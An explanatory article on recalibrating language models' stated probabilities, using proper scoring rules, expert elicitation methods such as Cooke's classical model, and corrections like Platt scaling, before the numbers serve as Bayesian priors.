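# Calibrating language models' stated confidence against human experts before Bayesian updating

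## What is being corrected, and why it matters for Bayes' rule

Calibrating a language model's stated confidence means correcting the probabilities it writes in its answers so that they better match how often events happen or the judgements of human experts. Stated confidence is the percentage, range or probability distribution in the answer, not a figure that researchers compute from the model's internals. Analysts now use these numbers in forecasts, risk models and statistical studies, where Bayes' rule combines them with new evidence. Many of the numbers are overconfident, and Bayes' rule does not correct for that.

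### Where models supply the probabilities

Language models are used to estimate probabilities mostly where data are scarce and experts are expensive. Risk analysts have long relied on elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from people. In a Delphi study, a common form of elicitation, experts give estimates with written reasons, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months, with specialists who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to fill in one model of AI-enabled cyberattacks, so they also had a language model answer as five different security specialists. *Open Problems in AI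 Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists Bayesian updating on new test results and incidents among the main attractions of this kind of risk modeling, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among its main obstacles.

Statisticians with small samples have a similar problem. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data arrive, and the prior strongly affects the result when there are few data. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) considers glioblastoma, a brain cancer with relatively few patients available for trials, where the doctors who could supply a prior are busy and need coaching in probability. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) uses a language model's priors for side effects in trials run across several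 hospitals, and reports that they could substantially reduce the number of patients a trial needs. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) describes the procedure for an ordinary regression, in which the analyst explains the problem and its variables to the model, and the model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient.

Forecasting is the use with the best public record. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. However, its human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. In a more direct contest, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the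 ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Leading systems in these comparisons can search for news, pool several models and process the answers before submitting them, whereas an analyst who simply asks a single model for a number gets one without any of these steps.

### Four kinds of stated confidence

A model may state how confident it is that its own answer is correct. For example, it might name a capital city and add "90%". This question has a right answer, so a perfect system would always give that answer with 100% confidence (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*).

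The probability of an event is different from confidence in an answer. Even a perfect forecaster may have to give a bill a 60% chance of passing, because the result depends partly on chance. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a model that answers "no, it will not pass" and adds "90% confident" has given the event a probability of 10%. Forecasters judge event probabilities by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Someone who answers every question about rain with the local average is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

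For a quantity, such as a cost or a success rate, the model may give an interval. The test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Zou and Liu cite a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues in which eleven models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz asked their simulated panelists for plausible ranges without specifying a percentage, and the ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. They warn against reading those ranges as calibrated intervals.

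Finally, a model may state a full distribution, which gives a probability to every range of values and can serve directly as a Bayesian prior. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. They drew the conditions at random from public data sets so that the answers were unlikely to appear in training text. The models chose the shape of each distribution as well as its parameters. A distribution can be wrong in its centre, its width, or both, and they found that the distributions' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

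### Two meanings of "expert distribution", and two kinds of uncertainty

"Expert distribution" can mean either one expert's own distribution over a quantity or the spread of estimates across a panel. Murray and colleagues collect the first kind by asking each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes the second kind as a histogram of its users' probabilities for each question. Dai and colleagues use these histograms to train their correction.

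The spread of experts' best guesses can differ greatly from how unsure each expert is. Suppose five engineers all put a failure rate at 10%, but each would accept anything from 2% to 40%. Their best guesses have no spread, although each engineer is very unsure. An analyst who narrowed a model's interval to match that spread would make the failure rate look nearly certain. Murray and colleagues keep both kinds of information by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing a simulated value from that expert's distribution. The combined result reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

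Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the event itself and would remain. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further training or context would let a model improve on 50% for heads. A person holding a coin of unknown bias would also say 50%. Ten heads in a row should change that person's estimate a lot but hardly affect the estimate of someone who has already tossed the coin a thousand times and found it fair, and a stated 50% doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the source of uncertainty also matters for what to do next, since a gap in factual knowledge is a reason to look something up or defer to someone else, while an ambiguous request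 is a reason to ask what the user meant.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner that has narrowed the chance of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. Bayesian analysts can mostly avoid this dispute because they have to specify which quantity is unknown. The prior over that quantity then represents the epistemic uncertainty, and the chance in each trial, once the quantity is fixed, represents the aleatoric uncertainty.

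### What a wrong input does to the posterior

Bayes' rule turns a prior probability into a posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75% is 3 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. The rule, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, then amounts to one multiplication:

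posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1/4 means the evidence is four times as probable if the claim is false.

Suppose a model gives an event a 95% probability, but only 75% of the events it put at 95% on similar past questions happened. New evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. An analyst who uses 95% as the prior multiplies odds of 19 to 1 by 1/4 and gets 4.75 to 1, a posterior of 83%. An analyst who first corrects the prior to 75% multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 1/4 and gets 0.75 to 1, a posterior of 43%, and so concludes that the event will probably not happen.

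Correct updating never changes the error in the odds, which stays at a factor of a little over six. In probabilities, though, the gap has grown from 20 points to 40. Had the evidence favoured the event, with a ratio of 4, the posteriors would have been 99% and 92%, and the mistake would have looked minor. So in this example overconfidence distorts the posterior probability most when the evidence contradicts the model, which is when the analyst most needs the evidence to count.

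The second example needs a prior with a width, which a single probability doesn't have. The unknown is therefore a success rate, and the prior is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) works as if the analyst had already seen α successes and β failures. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the larger the total α + β, the narrower the distribution and the more weight it has against new data. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(α + s, β + f).

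Suppose the model's answer amounts to a Beta(95, 5) prior, but its past record supports only Beta(7.5, 2.5). Ten trials then produce 4 successes. The table shows both priors and two others that each fix only half of the problem.

| Prior | What is wrong with it | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(95, 5) | centre and width | 0.95 | Beta(99, 11) | 0.90 |
| Beta(75, 25) | width only | 0.75 | Beta(79, 31) | 0.72 |
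| Beta(9.5, 0.5) | centre only | 0.95 | Beta(13.5, 6.5) | 0.675 |
| Beta(7.5, 2.5) | nothing | 0.75 | Beta(11.5, 8.5) | 0.575 |

Correcting only the prior's centre, and not its false precision, lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.72. Correcting only its weight lowers the estimate slightly more, to 0.675. The lighter prior reaches 0.675 after ten trials, while Beta(95, 5) would take a hundred trials with the same success rate.

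Width is also harder to learn. Dai and colleagues give the example of Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 0.6. If the analyst sees only whether a single event happened, both get the same score, so the outcome cannot show which had the right width. Yet models often get width wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that when models were asked for several priors of different strength, the more confident ones were often worse than the vaguer ones.

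### From the raw answer to the posterior

The repair has five steps:

1. Elicit: put a set of questions to the model in a fixed format and record what it states.
2. Compare the answers with known outcomes, or with experts' distributions for the same questions.
3. Fit a correction, called a recalibration map, which turns a stated probability or interval into a corrected one. In the odds example the map sends 95% to 75%.
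4. Check the map on held-out cases, questions with known answers that played no part in fitting it, using a score that rewards honest probabilities.
5. Update: apply the map to the model's answer on the new question, then apply Bayes' rule.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but it can matter a lot to the posterior. If the 75% in the example came from only 20 past questions, its standard error would be about 10 points. Corrected priors of 65% and 85% would both be reasonable, and the same evidence would lead to posteriors of 32% and 59%.

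The comparison in the second step is harder to settle, because many of the quantities that risk analysts want are never observed directly, such as the rate at which attackers of a given skill get past a given defence. A forecast of next month's election can be checked against the result, but Lorenz and Fritz point out that any one attack, whether it succeeds or fails, is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates.

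Some researchers correct the model's stated confidence against outcomes, because they define calibration as agreement with outcomes. Others use experts' distributions as the target, since experts can judge quantities that no outcome will settle, including how wide the uncertainty should be. Dai and colleagues train on both at once. Zou and Liu treat the model's estimate as "an input of unknown quality" and use the data at hand to set its weight. Other researchers doubt that the stated number measures the model's uncertainty at all. If they are right, the analyst should look for that uncertainty elsewhere.

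## Scoring probability judgements against outcomes and against experts

Penalising a stated probability by its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. An analyst who fitted a correction to minimise this penalty would make overconfidence worse.

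### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952. They write S(P, Q) for the expected score of someone who states the distribution P when the outcome comes from Q, with higher scores better. A rule is strictly proper if, for every P and Q,

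S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only when P = Q.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes q and states p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from the randomness of the event itself. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored worse than that on 200 four-option questions, so they would have done better by guessing at random and stating 25%.

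The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score rises only to just under 1, but the log score doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite. This severity suits Bayesian work because no evidence can move a prior of exactly 0 or 1.

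For a distribution over a quantity, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists as strictly proper. It treats "the value is at most x" as an event, takes the Brier score for that event, and adds up the results over every x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the value is at most x, y is the true value, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the units of the quantity, and for a single number with no spread it equals the absolute error. Suppose the true value is 60. A single guess of 50 scores 10. A forecast spread evenly from 45 to 55 scores 8.3, one from 40 to 60 scores 6.7, and one from 0 to 100 scores 9.3. So the CRPS penalises distributions that are too wide as well as too narrow.

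Gneiting and Raftery propose a similar score for intervals. For an interval from l to u that should miss the true value a share α of the time,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside).

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. If the true value is 62, the interval from 40 to 60 scores 20 + 80 = 100, and the interval from 30 to 70 scores 40. If the true value is 50, the narrower interval has the better (lower) score, 20 compared with 40.

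Coverage is easier to understand than the interval score but also easier to game. A forecaster who gives 19 extremely wide intervals and one extremely narrow one can reach 95% coverage without knowing anything. Low coverage also doesn't show whether the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage is noisy in small samples too. With 20 intervals and a true coverage rate of 95%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Both measures need a stated confidence level, and the ranges that Lorenz and Fritz collected didn't have one.

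### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the observed frequency of its events, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

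Ann and Ben each give probabilities for ten events, five of which happen. Ann says 50% every time. Ben says 90% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 10% for the other five, one of which happens.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Ann has the better ECE because she is perfectly calibrated, while Ben is overconfident by ten percentage points at both ends. But Ben has the better Brier score because he can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which Ann can't. His probabilities are therefore more useful as priors for these questions.

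The split also shows the limits of recalibration. A map that turns Ben's 90% into 80% and his 10% into 20% removes the reliability term and improves his Brier score to 0.16. No such map can raise his resolution, because it makes the same correction to every question on which he gave the same number. For the same reason, no such map can help Ann. A correction that uses more than the stated number can do better, so Dai and colleagues also give theirs the text of the question.

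Because uncertainty depends on the questions, comparing scores from different question sets can be misleading. If only 5% of events happen, a forecaster with no skill who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than Ben's 0.17. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual remedy, a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference such as the base rate. Ben's skill score is 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of questions grows.

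### Reliability diagrams and the faults of ECE

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and overconfidence gives a flatter one. Ben is overconfident, so his two points lie above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 90%. In Dai and colleagues' diagrams, the models' raw forecasts are overconfident, and the curves are closer to the diagonal after correction.

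ECE condenses the diagram into one number. Analysts sort forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|.

The best-known fault of ECE is the one behind Ann's perfect result. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They found a similar result in practice when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell, but the model got no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by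 only 9.7%. Training with a proper score did not prevent this. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's starting point, because it almost never stated low confidence and so had few chances to learn when doing so would improve its score.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for five events, of which four happen, and 80% for another five, of which three happen. With a separate bin for each stated value, the ECE is 0.20. With one bin for both, the average forecast is 70%, seven of the ten events happened, and the ECE is zero. Narrower bins don't solve this, because they contain fewer cases. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% for ten independent events, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency will average 12 points by chance. Partly for this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by Brier score and add a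 version of the diagram that smooths over the bins.

The two measures disagree on real forecasts too. Dai and colleagues tested their corrected version of Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. It had about half the human crowd's ECE (0.027 against 0.055) but about twice its Brier score (0.125 against 0.061), and lower is better on both. Some of the crowd's lead on the Brier score may come from later news, since the Polymarket data cover prices from a question's opening to its close. Even so, the crowd's forecasts would have made far better priors. ECE and the diagram are useful for diagnosing problems in a set of forecasts, but a proper score is safer for choosing between forecasters.

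### Measuring distance from experts

When nobody will ever observe the true value, a model's probability judgements can only be compared with those of experts. This comparison requires more than one number, because two distributions can differ in location, width and shape.

The simplest measure is the difference between the model's median and the experts' median. Over many questions, the mean absolute difference shows the typical size of the gap, and the mean signed difference shows whether the model tends to estimate higher or lower than the experts. A ratio is better for quantities that span orders of magnitude, such as attacks per year. The difference between 10 and 100 is the same as the difference between 910 and 1,000, but only the first would change most decisions.

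A ratio of spreads divides the width of the model's interval by the width of the experts' interval at the same level. The ratio matters for Bayes' rule because halving the width of a normal prior gives it four times the weight against new data. It makes sense only if both widths describe the same kind of distribution, either one expert's or a panel's.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. If h is the share of expert forecasts in each bin of a histogram, and q is the probability that the model gives to that bin, then

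KL(h, q) = Σ h × ln(h/q).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose 20% of experts put an event's probability below 30%, 60% put it between 30% and 50%, and 20% put it higher. A model that gives those bins 2%, 96% and 2% has a divergence of 0.64, while one that gives each bin a third has a divergence of 0.15. The measure therefore penalizes a distribution that is too narrow much more than one that is too wide, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a bin that any expert chose. Swapping h and q changes the narrow model's divergence to 0.36. The measure is related to the log score, since it equals the extra log score the model would incur, on average, when predicting the forecast of an expert picked at random.

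The result can only be as meaningful as the histogram. The Metaculus histograms count individual forecasts. Polymarket publishes only a price, so Dai and colleagues built substitute histograms from its price movements over time. If the price jumps after a news report, the histogram is wide even if traders agreed with one another throughout.

None of these measures shows whether a gap is large. The natural comparison is the gap between two panels of human experts who answered the same questions. Panels are small, and their results depend on who is on them. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels were 16.6 percentage points apart on average. A model 10 points from one of those panels would be closer to it than the other panel was, so it would be odd to reject the model for that gap.

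Suppose experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each panel averages the estimates of five people. Two panels from the same pool would then differ by about 10 points on average, through chance alone. A model that stated the exact average of the whole pool would still differ from either panel by about 7 points on average. Over many questions, the best ratio of the model-to-panel gap to the panel-to-panel gap that can be expected from an independent model is therefore about 0.7. A much lower ratio could mean that the model had seen the panel's published answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model is a worse substitute for the panel than another panel would be.

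Even a good ratio shows only that a model agrees with experts. A model can pass easily if the human panels disagree widely, and it also passes if it shares a mistake common to the experts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore count this agreement only as supporting evidence, but they treat poor calibration on similar questions with known answers as disqualifying.

### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, a risk analysis method that Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, combines outcomes and expert judgement by using outcomes to decide how much weight each expert should get. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, they state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

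Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15 seed questions for an elicitation lasting a day or more. Ideally, the seed questions come from the same field as the questions of interest and are about figures that will be published soon afterwards, such as vaccination rates in an official report due the following month. They should also have the same format as the questions of interest, since skill at one kind of probability judgement may not carry over to another.

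The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often the true values fell into each bin and computes

2M × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where M is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in each bin and p is the intended share. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. With ten questions, the best possible result is one, four, four and one true values in the four bins, which scores 0.83. An expert with three, two, two and three, whose 90% intervals missed six times out of ten, scores about 0.002.

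Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two hypothetical experts who give the same answers to ten questions, except that one has four medians equal to the true values. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane advise treating the score as a rough test with a threshold, often 0.05.

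The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over the whole range of plausible values. For a percentage, an expert who states 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.14, and one who states 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Calibration dominates the product because it can vary by orders of magnitude. If the expert who scored 0.83 has an information score of 0.55, and the one who scored 0.002 has 1.14, the first gets over 99% of the weight. Confident intervals earn an expert almost nothing unless they also contain the truth about as often as they should.

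Results from this method suggest caution in using raw expert judgement as a target. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgements helped a great deal, with only 6.7% of 222 combined distributions scoring below 0.05. In 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51%, clearly worse in 8%, and about the same in the rest. This comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them, but Hanea and Nane cite separate tests on other questions that led to the same conclusion.

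Some of the 73% may have been better calibrated than their scores suggested. The calculation assumes that seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, and one surprise can then push many true values the same way. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Testing a language model on a batch of forecasting questions about the same war or election raises the same problem.

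Calleo also notes the long-standing criticism that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Like coverage, it depends only on how many true values fall in each bin, so an expert could in principle earn a good score by deliberately missing at the right rate. Hanea and Nane reply that a cutoff above zero makes the weights strictly proper as the number of seed questions grows. This result is less reassuring when there are only ten or fifteen questions.

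### Weighting language models by their record

The method doesn't require a human expert. A language model can state three percentiles for any number of seed questions at little cost, which would ease the shortage of seed questions that limits human studies. But it is hard to find questions whose answers weren't in the model's training text. Hanea and Nane warn that briefing documents must not contain the seed answers, and training text may contain any published figure. The safest seed questions are about private data or events after the model's training ended.

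Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried a version of the idea on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They asked each model for a probability for every option and used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds to weight the models for that subject. They call the method "Cooke-style", but it has no separate calibration or information score. Each weight is instead proportional to the exponential of the model's average log score, where higher scores are better. This makes the weights much more even than Cooke's. The three leading models' overall results on MMLU-Pro would give them weights of about 41%, 35% and 24%.

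The benefit of weighting depended on how much the models differed. With seven models of mixed quality on MMLU-Pro, weighting raised accuracy from 83.8% with a plain average to 87.8%, but the best single model got 88.0% and the same Brier score as the weighted panel. An analyst could have used the seed questions to pick that model instead. Weighting helped more when the researchers added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics to a panel of three real models. Accuracy on economics was 89% with weights and 67% with a plain average.

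The study also has its own case of Ann and Ben. With the three leading models on MMLU-Pro, the weighted average had a better Brier score than a majority vote, 0.201 to 0.216, but more than twice the ECE, 0.114 to 0.051. (These Brier scores add up the squared gaps over all the options, so they are not comparable with those above.)

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from stating the intervals and distributions that risk analysts need, and Hanea and Nane's advice about format implies that success with one shouldn't count as evidence about the other. Lorenz and Fritz did have models state three percentiles for their ice-sheet panels, but they gave every simulated expert equal weight. Performance weights also leave each model's answers unchanged. If every model on a panel states intervals that are too narrow, the least overconfident one gets the most weight, but its intervals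 stay as narrow as before unless a recalibration map widens them.

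## The case for correcting stated probabilities with outcomes

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is as useful as an accurate one to anyone who knows about the error. Researchers who correct stated probabilities against outcomes treat a language model in much the same way. They can use its 95% even if it isn't a belief, as long as events given that probability happen at a fairly steady rate. They can estimate that rate from resolved questions, meaning those whose answers are now known.

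On this view, the corrected probability is the analyst's probability of the event given that the model stated 95%, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the events in a set of past questions happened, and the model stated 95% for 30% of those that happened and 10% of those that didn't. A stated 95% then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which turns even odds into 3 to 1, or 75%. If the model had stated 40% instead in the same cases, the corrected probability would still be 75%.

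Forecasts that score worse than a constant 50% can still contain useful information. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a line of cancer cells. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true, so stating 50% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. The two models did worse, with 0.288 and 0.277. Yet each model gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about 75% of the time (this share is the AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, and guessing gives 50%). The models erred mainly by giving probabilities that were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues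 fitted a correction with two parameters for each field of biology on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correction lowered the Brier scores to 0.206 and 0.200. Telling the models to start from 50% worked less well, because it improved calibration only modestly and made the models worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

The same team also retrained an open model on 96,000 similar cases, and it scored 0.177, or 0.171 after the same correction. But retraining requires access to a model's weights, while a correction requires only stated probabilities and outcomes. An analyst can therefore also correct a commercial model that is available only through its interface.

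### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

John Platt proposed the best-known correction in 1999 for an older kind of classifier. The usual version for forecasts works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

For example, the slope a might be 0.6 and the intercept b might be 0. A stated 95% has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.6 gives 1.77, which converts back to odds of 5.85 to 1, or 85%.

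A slope below 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them all away from it. Medical researchers interpret the slope in the same way. For example, *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) treats a fitted slope below 1 as a sign that predicted risks are too extreme. The intercept shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which corrects a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low.

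The earlier example, in which a stated 95% should become 75%, could come from a low slope or from a mixture of slope and intercept. The two maps agree at 95% but differ a lot elsewhere:

| Stated | a = 0.6, b = 0 | a = 0.37, b = 0 | a = 0.6, b = −0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 70% | 63% | 54% |
| 95% | 85% | 75% | 75% |

An analyst therefore needs resolved questions from the whole range of stated values, and not only from the confident end.

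The analyst fits the map by choosing the a and b that give the best log score on the resolved questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for forecasts on ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources. It also tries a version with a separate offset for each source and a penalty on large offsets. The penalty keeps the offsets for sources with few questions close to the shared correction. The paper corrects each forecast with a map fitted to all the others, and warns that the results may be too optimistic because those others can include forecasts of the same question made on different dates.

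Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite. The analyst can first replace 100% with a slightly lower cap, but the corrected probability then depends on the cap. With a slope of 0.6, a cap of 99% gives 94%, and a cap of 99.9% gives 98%. Dai and colleagues avoid the need for a cap by applying a logistic curve to the stated probability itself instead of its log-odds. However, their corrected probabilities cannot fall outside the range between the values that the curve assigns to 0% and 100%.

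Human judgement often needs the same kind of correction. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Their average slope was about 0.28, which corrects a stated 95% to about 70%. The study also notes that if someone shrinks every judgement towards 50% by the same rule, refitting the correction undoes the shrinkage exactly, so a distortion that is the same on every question does no harm once the analyst has corrected it.

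The gains on forecasting questions are modest but fairly common. The review *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that Platt scaling improved forecasting bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Dai and colleagues found that Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to modern neural networks in 2017, is Platt scaling without the intercept. It divides the log-odds by a number called the temperature, T, so a slope of 0.6 corresponds to a T of 1.67. It needs less data than Platt scaling because it has only one parameter to fit, but it always leaves a stated probability of 50% unchanged.

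Without an intercept, temperature scaling cannot fully calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but gets fewer than half of its answers right. The model's log-odds are all positive and stay positive when divided by any temperature, so its corrected confidence never falls below 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that the model's ECE must then exceed the gap between 50% and its accuracy. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the study answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction and 0.262 after temperature scaling. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030, because the intercept can lower confidence below 50%.

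### Binning, isotonic regression and beta calibration

Platt scaling assumes that the correction is a straight line in log-odds, while histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, assumes almost nothing about its shape. The analyst groups past forecasts by stated probability and replaces each new forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Suppose a model gave 40 events probabilities between 90% and 100%, and 30 of them happened. Every new forecast in that range then becomes 75%.

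The method corrects forecasts of 91% and 99% to the same probability, and chance can give a higher bin a lower corrected probability. If eight of ten events happened in the 80–90% bin and seven of ten in the 90–100% bin, raising a forecast from 85% to 95% lowers the corrected probability from 80% to 70%.

Isotonic regression, from the same two authors in 2002, rules out such reversals by considering only maps that never decrease and choosing the one with the smallest squared error against the outcomes. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the past forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and replaces both with the average of their outcomes. It then checks the new block against its neighbours and repeats until the estimates never decrease.

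| Stated probability | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

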